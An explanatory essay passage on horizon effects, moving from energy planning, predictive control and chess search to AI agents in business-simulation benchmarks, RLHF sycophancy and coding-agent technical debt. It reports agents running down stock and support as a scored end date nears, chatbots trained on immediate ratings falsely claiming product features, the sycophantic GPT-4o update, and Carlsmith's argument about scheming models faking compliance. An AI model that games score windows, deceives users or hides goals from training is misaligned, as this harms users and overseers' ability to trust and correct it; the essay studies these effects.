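Running the model beyond the year of interest is a more direct solution, but it makes the calculation larger. Of the 181 studies that gave enough detail, only 15 reported extending the horizon this way. Many stopped at a year used in climate policy, most often 2050. As that year approaches, horizons seem to be getting shorter by about one year per year of publication, although the uncertainty range for this trend extends to zero. The figure of 15 is probably an undercount, because some modellers may extend their horizons without saying so and the review left out government reports.

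An energy storage operator can test whether a planning horizon is long enough. Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, consider an operator who buys and sells electricity, plans over T periods and commits to the first H. The operator solves the problem twice. The first solution must end with the lowest charge that the battery can reach by period T, and the second with the highest. If both solutions can have the same charge at the end of period H, nothing that happens after T can make the committed decisions wrong. Prat and colleagues prove this, and also that the horizon is too short if the two charges cannot be equal.

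In the illustration, the battery operator commits to the first 24 hours of a plan. With a 36-hour plan, the best choices for those 24 hours depend on prices after hour 36. With a 48-hour plan and a different price forecast, two price paths after hour 48 lead to the same choices. That alone doesn't prove that 48 hours are enough, since a third path might change them. Calculating the plan twice, once requiring the battery to end empty and once requiring it to end full, replaces checking every possible price path.

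Prat and colleagues also show that a sufficient horizon need not exist. Earlier work shows that a horizon is long enough if the planned charge hits both its upper and lower limits. A large store that fills slowly may never reach both, so distant prices can keep affecting what the operator should do today. When the gap between the two charges is small but not zero, Prat and colleagues can still bound how much the operator loses by planning with too short a horizon. Their proofs assume that the operator knows the prices inside the planning horizon.

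### Safe for now

Factories and vehicles often use *model predictive control*, which Faulwasser and Grüne also call receding-horizon control. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, measures the new state and plans again. It may never carry out the departure from the turnpike at the end of a plan, because it replans before then. But the short horizon creates another danger when the system has limits it must not exceed.

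A controller has *recursive feasibility* if having a plan that respects the limits now guarantees that it will also have one at the next step. A controller can lose this property when its plans stop too early, because a plan can respect the limits up to its last step and still end in a state from which a violation is unavoidable.

For example, suppose x is now the unstable machine's output, which must not exceed 10, and the control u must lie between −1 and 1. The controller maximises output over the next three steps. When x is above 5, it grows even under the strongest braking, because 1.2x − 1 is greater than x. Every state above 5 therefore eventually leads to a violation, but from just above 5 this takes many steps.

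Starting from 4, the controller finds a plan that goes to 5.8, 7.96 and 10, all within the limit, and takes the first step. From 5.8 it finds another acceptable plan, through 7.96 and 9.17 to 10, and again takes the first step. At 7.96 it has no acceptable plan left, because even full braking leads to 8.55, 9.26 and then 10.11, which is over the limit. The mistake was the first step from 4, which took the output above 5, but the controller did not detect it because both plans stayed within the limit as far ahead as it looked.

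Looking further ahead would delay this controller's violation but not prevent it. With a lookahead of thirty steps, the controller would move to about 5.03, the highest output from which it can stay within the limit until the end of its plan. Its next plan would end one step later, and it could not stay within the limit that long. The violation would come after about thirty steps instead of three, which gives an operator more time to intervene. Designers usually require each plan to end in a state that the controller can hold indefinitely, which here means an output of at most 5.

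Unlike the machine with no terminal cost, this controller never reaches a final day, because its horizon moves forward with it. The harm occurs because the controller relies on a future that each plan leaves out.

### The horizon effect in chess

Early chess programs had the same difficulty. They could not follow every line of play to checkmate, so they searched a fixed number of half-moves, or plies, and then valued each position they reached, mostly by counting pieces. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the resulting errors the *horizon effect*.

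The simplest case is a search of one ply. White's queen can take a protected rook. The material count after the capture looks good for White because the search stops before Black takes the queen.

*Quiescence search* is a partial remedy. The program continues along unsettled lines until the position is quiet, rather than counting pieces in the middle of an exchange. It usually follows only captures, because following every move would take too long. This corrects the error with the queen and the rook but leaves other losses hidden.

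Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives a classic example. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* describes the position in modern notation: White's bishop stands on a4, and Black's pawns are about to win it. The bishop can retreat, but a pawn then advances and traps it. A three-ply search covers the retreat, the pawn's advance and one more white move. The quiescence search that follows finds the capture of the bishop, so the program searches for a better move.

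The program finds a pawn move that attacks Black's knight. Black takes the pawn and White retreats the bishop, which uses up the three plies. The quiescence search finds no capture that wins the bishop, because the move that traps it is an ordinary pawn advance. The program therefore scores the line as if White had given up a pawn to save the bishop, although White will still lose the bishop.

On the program's next turn, the threat is back within the search horizon, and the program looks for another way to delay it. Berliner expected it to give up a rook for a bishop next. He had seen programs continue in this way for five or six moves and go from a clearly better position to a hopeless one. Each sacrifice is like the surcharge on the unpaid heating bill. The program accepts any sacrifice smaller than the loss it appears to avoid, and can make another on the next move. Replanning doesn't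 help because the distortion affects the plan's first move, which is the one the program plays.

Berliner called this the negative horizon effect. He also described a positive one, in which a program takes a small benefit too early because a larger one lies beyond its search. In his example, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. Pushing it immediately lets Black give up a knight for it, leaving White to win with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously difficult. Two preparatory bishop moves would get the pawn through without allowing that exchange, but their benefit doesn't appear within three plies. There is a similar error in energy models that select gas turbines over wind farms because the turbines' benefits fit inside the horizon.

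Other programmers had tried extending the search by two plies whenever it found a new best line. This exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out, such as the pawn advance that traps the bishop. The search can still miss a threat that takes two moves, and Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon was not enough. He suggested applying the same rules in the main search and the quiescence search, so that a program could not gain by moving a problem from one to the other. He also suggested keeping a description of every threat found during the search and checking whether each was still present at the end.

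Later chess programs had the same problem. The Chessprogramming Wiki quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who in 1992 still called such delaying moves "an unresolved defect of chess programs".

### Designers and evaluators

Scoring windows resemble these problems most closely in their mechanics. A score that stops at T assigns zero value to whatever state remains, as does a control problem without a terminal cost. In both cases, how far the distortion extends back from T depends mainly on how long consequences take to arrive. The chess examples also show that a policy may make repeated sacrifices to keep a loss beyond the horizon, so the hidden loss can grow while the score looks stable.

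A control engineer usually has a model of the system and chooses the terminal cost. In the linear-quadratic example, the engineer knows that deviations grow by 20% per step and can calculate that the cost of bringing a final deviation x under control is 1.952x². Using that as the terminal cost gives a gain of 0.794 at every step, including the last. An evaluator who scores a sales team or a piece of software, by contrast, often doesn't know how long the consequences will take to arrive or how large they will be, and so can't calculate a comparable terminal cost.

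The engineer can also see what the plan does to the final state, since an empty reservoir is easy to notice. Many outstanding liabilities cannot be observed so directly. The one in the thirty-day example does not show up in the score, so to find it the evaluator would have to inspect the actions and know that the risky one can cause a loss ten days later.

Theoretical guarantees are also harder to use when an evaluator doesn't know what a policy can run down or what debts it can create. The turnpike argument requires a limit on how much a policy can gain by running things down, and Prat and colleagues' test requires the two extreme states in which a battery can end. Without that knowledge, the evaluator can't supply either. A one-off project may not have a steady state.

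Game search is closer to the evaluator's situation, even though a chess programmer knows the rules perfectly. Quiescence search delays scoring a position until unsettled moves have been played out, and it works only if the programmer has correctly listed which moves count as unsettled. A search that extends only captures settles every exchange but still misses a pawn advance that traps a bishop. Similarly, an evaluator who waits for all pending payments to clear before scoring an insurance salesman can miss an underpriced flood policy because no claim has been filed yet.

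## Do AI agents behave differently as the end of a test approaches?

A control engineer can see a terminal effect in a plan's equations, but to find one in a trained neural network, researchers usually have to watch what the network does near the end of a test. They have done this with small networks that learn physical tasks by trial and error, and more recently with large language models that run simulated companies for a fixed number of days.

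### Agents with and without a clock

Pardo and colleagues trained some agents with only the usual description of their surroundings and gave others the time remaining in the episode as well. In the Last Moment problem described earlier, only the agents that received the remaining time could learn to save their jump for the final step. A simulated one-legged robot that earned points for moving forward, when also given the remaining time, learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit. This gains a little distance and leaves the robot badly placed to continue, but the episode ends before that can affect its score.

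Hiding the remaining time from an agent makes training harder. The agent meets the same situation sometimes with hundreds of steps left and sometimes with one, so the rewards that follow vary for no reason it can detect. For tasks that continue after the time limit, Pardo and colleagues recommended a different correction. When the limit interrupts an episode, the training program adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, so the agent no longer gains by lunging just before the limit.

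These 2017 experiments used networks that are tiny by today's standards. They show that an agent can develop a terminal effect from rewards alone.

### Companies with a last day

Language models usually learn when a test will end because someone tells them. In the business simulations below, the model is given an objective and an end date but is not trained on the score, so any terminal effect comes from how it plans towards that objective and date.

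*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a model in charge of a subscription-software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds development and support, and negotiates with large clients. The company pays most costs immediately, while customers pay every 30 days and decide at each bill whether to stay. The score is the company's final cash balance. If the balance falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and stops operating.

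*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) places eight companies in one market, also for 500 days. Each company sells three products from stock and starts with $500,000 in cash. The score is the final cash plus a salvage value for unsold stock, minus the starting value calculated the same way. Salvage prices are low. For example, a unit of the middle product costs $48 to buy, sells for $75 at the initial price and adds $15 to the final value if it is still in the warehouse on the last day. The score does not include capacity, product knowledge or customers' goodwill.

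The agents in CEO Arena are told that the end of the run matters. They start each simulated week in a fresh conversation, with their own notes and a briefing that includes the current day and the length of the run. Their standing instructions tell them to compare the payback of an investment with the days remaining, and add that "projects, knowledge, and capacity have no separate terminal score value". Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the horizon gives companies a reason to avoid late investments.

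That reason applies from a different date for each kind of investment. The largest research project typically takes 150 days to complete, so one started after day 350 will usually finish too late to earn anything. The first capacity expansion costs $12,000, takes 21 days to build and adds room for 30 more sales a day. If the company uses all of that capacity for the middle product, the expansion pays for itself in about 18 days of operation, so the last sensible day to order one is about day 461. New stock takes between five and ten days to arrive, so restocking remains worthwhile until the last week or two. An evaluator who looked only at the final ten days would see restocking stop but miss the end of research several months earlier.

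### Selling the last stock

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol came first and second of the nine managers that Yan and colleagues compared. Over 24 runs each, they finished with an average of about $632,000 and $613,000 in cash, and stock with an average salvage value of only $1,090 and $1,364. The companies had started with stock that had a salvage value of $16,000.

Yan and colleagues describe the end of one Astra run. On day 490, Astra set the reorder targets for all three products to zero, starting the next day. Over the last ten days, the company bought nothing, took in $39,775 and paid out $5,840. It finished with 53 units in the warehouse and a score of $68,228. Yan and colleagues picked this run as an illustration after seeing the results, but chose one near the middle of Astra's range rather than its best.

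The timing fits the end date closely. The most expensive product takes ten days to arrive, so a unit ordered on day 491 would arrive on day 501. Weak demand is a poor explanation, because the company sold almost $4,000 of goods a day in this period, compared with an average of about $2,900 a day across all of Astra's runs.

Letting the stock run out added an estimated $17,000, a quarter of the final score. At the initial prices, goods that sell for $39,775 cost about $25,000 to buy. Replacing them would have used that money and returned about $8,000 in salvage value.

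A company that stayed open would suffer less harm, because it would still have the $25,000 and could buy new stock. But 53 units would last about a day, and deliveries take five to ten days. The company would have little to sell for about a week and would lose around $1,400 a day in gross profit, and some customers would buy elsewhere.

Low final stock alone is weaker evidence than the order on day 490. The starting stock was large, enough for 20 days at the company's full initial capacity, and a good manager might reduce it whatever the end date. In one run, Astra cut its reorder targets on day 7 because it had more stock than it needed. It is more informative to compare Sol and Astra with one of the other nine managers, a simple program that has fixed reorder targets and ignores the date. The program ended with stock worth $4,000 on average, exactly the value of stock at its target levels.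 Sol and Astra ended with about a third of that or less.

Yan and colleagues also checked whether the salvage value affected their ranking. When they removed it from all 216 company results in the main evaluation, the order did not change, and the same three agents had a positive average.

| Manager | Average score | Average salvage value | Score without salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 | $1,090 | $115,850 |
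| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,440 | $1,360 | $97,080 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,040 | $2,630 | $5,410 |
| Fixed rules | −$47,300 | $4,000 | −$51,300 |

This check is a poor test of whether agents run down their stock as the end approaches. An agent that has sold its stock has almost no salvage value to lose, and the cash from the late sales stays in its score. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that rescoring old runs cannot show how the agents would behave under a different reward or horizon.

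Another way to rescore the same runs is to value stock at its purchase price, which is closer to its worth for a company that stays open. This raises the value of the starting stock from $16,000 to $51,800. Astra's average falls to about $84,000 and Sol's to about $66,000. The average for third-placed Qwen 3.8 Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, goes from a gain of $8,000 to a loss of about $22,000. The ranking still doesn't change, so the rescored results support the conclusion that Astra and Sol manage better than the others. But whether Qwen made money depends on how the stock it no longer has is valued.

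### A budget for the final weeks

In CEO-Bench, only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times with the same random seed and described the best run.

| Model | Final cash in the best run | Bankrupt runs | Customers in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | Kept into the last week |
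| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | Fell to zero by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | Fell to zero around the middle of the run |

Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, kept its customers, but it also planned for the end of the run. A program it wrote on day 469 forecasts cash for the five remaining weeks and budgets less and less for operations, which in this simulation pays for customer support and preventing outages. The budget is $35,000 for the first week, $28,000 for each of the next two, $14,000 for the fourth and $7,000 for the last.

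A shrinking customer base explains only a small part of this. In the program's central case, 85% of customers renew when a bill falls due. The company would lose about a fifth of its initial 7,061 customers by the end, while weekly operations spending falls by four-fifths. Fable 5 also set the whole schedule in advance, so the cuts in the last two weeks were not a reaction to sales in those weeks.

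Cutting support in the last week doesn't reduce the final balance by much. Unresolved complaints make customers more likely to leave, but they leave when a bill arrives, and most customers' next bill falls after day 500. The same cut in week 40 would have lost the company renewals that still counted towards the final balance.

Fable 5's program also uses the billing calendar in another way. For one week, when only 325 customers have bills due, it switches the product to a cheaper tier of AI model and assumes that 8% of those customers will renew. Everyone else also gets the worse service but doesn't have to decide whether to renew that week. This trick relies on the lag between the worse service and those later decisions. It doesn't depend on the end of the run, so it could recur every month.

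The program is a forecast, so it shows what Fable 5 intended rather than what the company spent. It also suggests the company had little value left to use up. In its figures, the average bill in the first of the five weeks was $169, and a customer used about $150 of computing in 30 days, before any spending on support. In the central case, cash rises by only about $16,000 over the period. Someone who took over the company on day 501 would have had annoyed customers, but would not have lost a very profitable business.

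### Weak demand and poor management

GPT-5.6 Sol's best run in CEO-Bench ended with no customers and $11.3 million in the bank. This is consistent with run-down, but the end date alone doesn't explain why Sol let its customers go 80 days early. A customer who was still paying on day 420 could have paid two more bills before the end, so keeping those customers would have raised the score if they were profitable.

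Sol may have stopped investing much earlier, when new development could no longer pay for itself, and then gradually lost customers, which would be a terminal effect with a long lag. But customers also become harder to keep as the simulation goes on, because a competitor repeatedly raises the quality they expect and its regular product launches have a greater effect later in the run. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor in tests with another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task became much easier. A manager facing rising costs and thin margins might reasonably close the business even with no end date in view.

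In CEO Arena, Sol's notes show that it was responding to demand long before the end. On day 231 of one run, it reduced its capacity and cut a reorder target. In its notes, Sol advised against keeping unused capacity "just for terminal value". The remark shows that Sol was considering the end of the run with more than half of it left, but the capacity was already idle, so weak demand was also a reason to reduce it.

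The end date explains Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour even less well. It built a larger early customer base than Fable 5, then lost all of it around the middle of the run. On day 231 it analysed recent renewals and found that none of the about 10,600 customers who had joined one of its plans later had stayed. It had time to rebuild, with more than half the run left, but according to Chen and colleagues it became more passive once it had a cash cushion. This looks like a response to a collapse in demand, followed by a missed opportunity.

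Poor management is a real possibility in all these cases, because the agents make expensive mistakes with months to go. In one CEO Arena run, a model called Doubao Seed 1.8 raised two reorder targets to 10,000 units on day 105 and spent $469,372 on stock the next day. That left it with $57 in cash, and it went bankrupt on day 110 with a full warehouse. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 and Sol did worse in commercial coding tools than in Chen and colleagues' own simple software, apparently in part because they took fewer actions per simulated day. Two of Sol's three runs in the main experiment went bankrupt at around day 190, so a single successful run is weak evidence of how Sol's runs usually end.

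Run-down is also unnecessary for a high score in this simulation. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that keeps its prices fixed and ignores when the run ends. While it has enough cash, it spends a fixed daily amount on development and, from day 20, another fixed daily amount on advertising. It finished with $15.76 million, more than any language model. The comparison slightly favours the program, since Chen and colleagues chose the best of 24 versions on the same random seed. If the winning version had stopped all development and advertising for the last 30 days, it would have saved at most about $208,000, or 1.3% of its final cash. Choosing managers by final cash in CEO-Bench would therefore favour run-down much less than ordinary competence.

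Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version and told the models to maximise cash over that period. No model finished above its starting balance, which Chen and colleagues interpret as weakness at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. Early spending on growth may also help explain the result. In its best 500-day run, Fable 5's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 while it paid for growth, and a 50-day run would leave little time to earn that back.

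The 50-day version could be more useful because it could show how a model responds to the end date. Both versions begin with the same company, so a model that responds should spend much less on development and advertising in the short version than in the first 50 days of the 500-day version. Chen and colleagues report the cash balances for this test but not the spending behind them. Low balances in the short version could mean that the models kept investing as if they had 500 days, or that they cut back and managed badly.

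### Unpaid bills and late gambles

The rules of a simulation determine which terminal effects can appear in it. CEO Arena mostly rules out deferred bills, because companies cannot borrow and must pay for stock, projects and capacity when they commit to them. Large orders must be delivered by day 500 at the latest, and the simulation offers only those that leave time for delivery. A company can still finish with unresolved complaints and dissatisfied customers, which the score does not count. The easiest ways to gain from the end are therefore to use up stock and skip investment, and Yan and colleagues observed the first of these.

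Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. The instructions say that only the final bank balance counts, so a model has good reason to let its stock run out and collect the machine's cash before the last day. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average balance of $15,515 over five runs.

A model can finish the simulation with some costs unpaid. The machine's location charges $2 a day, and a model goes bankrupt only after failing to pay for more than ten consecutive days. Skipping the last ten payments would save $20, too little to affect the ranking. Refunds could matter more, because Andon Labs built in unhappy customers who may demand costly refunds at any time. If a model sells poor goods in the last week and the complaints come after the test ends, its final balance includes the sales but not the refunds. The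 ranking lists only final balances, so it doesn't show whether a model settled its complaints or left them open.

In theory, late gambles should be attractive in CEO-Bench because bankruptcy limits a company's losses to the cash it has. Eight models ended their best runs with between $33,000 and $75,000. A company with $50,000 on day 490 would give up the same $50,000 whether a bet lost $50,000 or $500,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues stress that an instruction to maximise a plain total is enough to make an agent gamble in such a situation, even if it has no taste for risk.

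Chen and colleagues describe no last-minute risk-taking among the eight models they tested. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash. This fits the other half of the theory, in which an agent with little money and many rounds left is careful to survive. But the simulation is a weak test of behaviour in the final days, because it offers few bets that pay out so quickly. Research takes days to weeks, and negotiations with large clients include delays before each reply. To find out whether models take last-minute risks, an experimenter would have to add a bet that settles before the end if it succeeds and after the end if it fails.

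### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would run the same model in the same market twice, changing only the stated end date from day 500 to day 600, and compare what the model does between days 450 and 500. If the end date caused Astra to stop ordering on day 490, it should still be restocking on that day in the longer run and stop around day 590. If it stopped on day 490 in both runs, something else would be the cause. Each run has to state its own end date from day 1, because the agents write plans in their notes and would carry an old date forward.

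Weak demand needs a separate test, in which the experimenter could reduce the number of customers around day 300 and see whether the agent makes the same cuts as it does before the end. To measure the cost of a run-down, the experimenter could let the companies continue past day 500 under a common manager. CEO Arena already has a fixed-rule manager that needs no language model, so this would take little compute. Starting from a saved state on day 490, one copy of the company would follow Astra's order to stop buying and the other would keep its previous targets. The fixed-rule manager would then run both until day 600, and the difference in their final value would estimate what the run-down cost or saved.

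To detect a change in behaviour near the end of a test, reorder targets, support budgets and research spending are much better measures than final scores alone, because an agent sets them directly. Yan and colleagues ran the same set of markets three times with the same random seed, and Astra's average score ranged from about $55,000 to $105,000. The $17,000 gain from selling the last stock would be hard to detect against that variation.

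Repeated two-player games are a simpler test of this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating in any single round, but both do better if they cooperate throughout. When both know which round is last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Backward induction extends this reasoning to every earlier round, but people often cooperate for a while and stop near the end. An experimenter can tell one copy of a model that round 10 is the last, tell another that there will be 20 rounds, and leave the number open for a third. Any consistent difference in round 10 is due to what the model was told about the end. But the game is a standard textbook example, so a model may cheat in the last round because it has learned that this is the expected answer. Unfamiliar payoffs and a business setting would make that less likely.

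### Goals that outlast the episode

All these tests assume that an agent has no interest in what happens after the score is final. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training on short episodes doesn't guarantee such indifference. He defines an episode as the period whose results training actively pushes a model to optimise. Training gives the model no direct reason to care about what happens after that period, but it doesn't necessarily remove such concerns either.

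Suppose developers train one model that aims for a high balance on day 500 and another that aims for a company that does well for years. On most days both would set sensible prices and answer complaints, so their rewards would differ noticeably only when their aims conflict. On day 490, the second model would restock and score about $17,000 less than the first, and repeated training on such endings would push it towards the first model's behaviour. The longer-term goal could survive if such conflicts are rare in the training episodes or the loss is small compared with ordinary variation in scores.

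A goal of this sort would prevent run-down if it concerned the company's customers, but Carlsmith is worried about models whose long-term goals differ from what their developers want. Such a model might comply with training and run down its stock as the others do, because a high score makes developers less likely to change its goals. It would then behave on day 490 like a model whose goals don't extend to day 501. Moving the end date in an experiment can show whether a model responds to the date, but it can't establish that the model's goals stop there.

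## Which costs of deployed AI systems appear only after they have been scored?

The models that ran the simulated companies were given an end date at the start, but most deployed AI systems have no such date. A user rates a chatbot's answer when the conversation ends, tests score a coding agent's program when it is submitted, and a company judges a new recommendation algorithm after a trial of a week or two. The consequences continue after scoring, and a system can gain from this even if it has no information about when scoring stops, as the haulage firm's maintenance schedule did.

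A cost that appears after an AI system has been scored may be one that the score simply missed. To show that optimisation moved the cost past the end of the scoring window, a researcher needs to test a second policy, selected less strongly for the same score, and check whether it leads to smaller costs after scoring.

### Ratings given before the purchase

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or a model standing in for them, compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to predict how the advice will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic about bad advice.

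*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference with a shopping task. The chatbot has a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products, and the user has to ask it for this information. A user who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying twice as much as necessary gives 0.5. If the user needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it, an honest answer leads the user to buy nothing and get 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one of them has it, the user ends the conversation pleased but buys that television and gets −1.

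Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings given straight after each conversation. The chatbots were small open models from Meta, and a larger model played the users and judged the conversations. In a shopping task, satisfaction rose steadily with training while true utility fell, ending below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The gap between satisfaction and utility also widened in two other tasks, recommending restaurants and advising students on courses.

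Their alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), delays the rating. A language model simulates what the user buys and what they then learn about it before the judge gives a rating. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it works out the product's qualities without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated product by exaggerating. Under this training, satisfaction and utility rose together.

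Liang and colleagues then randomly assigned 200 people to use one of the two kinds of chatbot. Each participant asked about products, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
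| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbots' first ratings differed by far less than individual participants did, so an evaluator who used only those ratings would have judged the chatbots equal. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating also had no detectable correlation with true utility.

This is fairly good evidence of displaced costs, because utility fell further as training on the immediate rating went on, and the model at the start of training serves as the less optimised policy. But that comparison relies on simulated users. The study with people compared only the two trained chatbots, so it can't show whether immediate ratings made the chatbot worse than the original model. Liang and colleagues did test the original model on general benchmarks, where training on immediate ratings made small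 differences, mostly for the worse. On one test, the rate of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 68.5% to 70.0%.

The delay is only part of the problem, because a judge with access to the product table could have caught the false claim immediately. The early rating fails because the user can't yet check the answer. Waiting helps only if the user learns the truth in the meantime. In this experiment, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would not mark down a chatbot that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

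### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with a real product in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

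The training had included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI says that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

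That resembles the shopping experiment in that a person clicks a button before acting on the answer. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs reward. The restored version offers a rough comparison, though OpenAI had optimised it too. The account supports a link between the new reward and more flattering answers, but OpenAI published no measure of what happened to people who followed the bad advice.

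The main weakness of OpenAI's trial may have been what it measured rather than how long it ran. Before the release, the company tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had already said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and its sycophancy was plain within two days of the full release. OpenAI says the trial lacked the right signals and its release checks included no test for sycophancy. A longer trial with the same measures might have given the same favourable result.

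### Code that an agent must later extend

Coding agents are programs in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands. In SWE-bench, a widely used test of such agents, they must fix reported problems in real software projects, and hidden tests score each change. Each task starts from code that the project's developers wrote, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier changes. When a change meets an immediate need but creates extra work later, programmers call that work *technical debt*. Any such work is still to come when the tests score the code at submission.

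Several benchmarks from 2026 make agents continue from their own earlier work. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 73 features from real projects in stages, without telling them whether earlier stages had passed. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. For the strongest agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%.

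A longer task gives more chances to fail, so this fall doesn't show that the agents' code became harder to work with. The features had 3.6 stages on average. If each stage had an independent 62.7% chance of success, only about 19% of features of that length would pass every stage, less than the observed 28.5%. The dependence between stages is more informative. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% after a failed one. Some of that gap must come from hard projects and weak agents, which produce failures at every stage. But Wang and colleagues read the agents' records and found inherited defects in 72.9% of the later stages that failed. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

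*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. It scores 13 agents in two ways. One score starts every round from a correct reference solution. The other leaves the agent with its own code, takes the best of four attempts and gives nothing for any round after the first failure. Most agents score 22 to 40 points lower on the second, and Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 78.9 to 44.0. But an agent with a 79% chance of passing each round, whatever code it started from, would average only about 37% over nine rounds in a single attempt, because it would get nothing after its first failure. Taking the best of four attempts would raise that figure, but by less if the agent keeps failing in the same places. The scoring rule could therefore account for much of the 35-point drop.

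*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether code gets worse as agents extend it, using 36 programming problems that agents extend in three to eight steps. In one, the agent first writes a search tool for Python files, then has to add other languages and new kinds of search. An agent that builds Python into every part of the first version will have to rewrite a good deal later.

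*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Each function's complexity is its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average cost of a step more than doubled between the first and the last, and the pass rate on tests of the basic requirements fell from 64.6% to 35.5%.

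Code that people maintain also decays, but less often. In 473 public Python projects, erosion rose in 53% of the histories, and the typical increase per change was about a fifth of the agents' average. This comparison is rough, since a developer's change may be a small correction while each step of the benchmark adds a substantial feature. The falling pass rate doesn't show that erosion caused the failures, because later steps may be harder for reasons unrelated to the earlier code.

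The same study also tested prompts that listed bad habits to avoid. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Someone choosing between the two prompts by test results would therefore keep the one that produces more tangled code. With GPT-5.3 Codex, the share of steps that passed every test stayed at 11.2%, but the share that passed the tests of the basic requirements fell from 60.7% to 57.1%. The cleaner code did not produce more passes with either model within the few steps that Orlanski and colleagues scored, so any benefit from it must come later, if it comes at all.

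### The same task from two starting points

Testing whether an agent's earlier work makes the next task harder requires holding that task fixed. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) compares agents that continue from their own code with agents that receive the official code for each task. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, also looked for the source of the difference. They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and ran each later task twice with the same agent, once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. They tested five coding systems, each with two language models, which produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

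Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When the tests of earlier tasks also had to pass, success fell 14 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because at the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. The gap in solving the new task also grew, from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

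Pan and colleagues then separated the cases in which the agent's code already failed earlier tests, about two-thirds of the total. Agents almost never repaired these failures, and they solved the new task 7.6 points less often when starting from their own code than from the developers' code. In the remaining third, the disadvantage disappeared. After excluding tasks that earlier changes had already solved, and a few that the researchers couldn't check, agents did slightly better from their own code, by 2.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). None of the six properties of the earlier changes that Pan and colleagues examined, such as size and complexity, predicted when an agent's own code would hinder it.

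This result weakens the case that the problems appear only after scoring. If an agent starts the second task with a failing test from the first, the first score already includes that failure. The later trouble comes mostly from leaving the failure unfixed, and much less from code that passed its tests but proved hard to extend. However, the sequences were short and the typical developer's change was only 17 lines long, so technical debt that builds more slowly may not have had time to appear.

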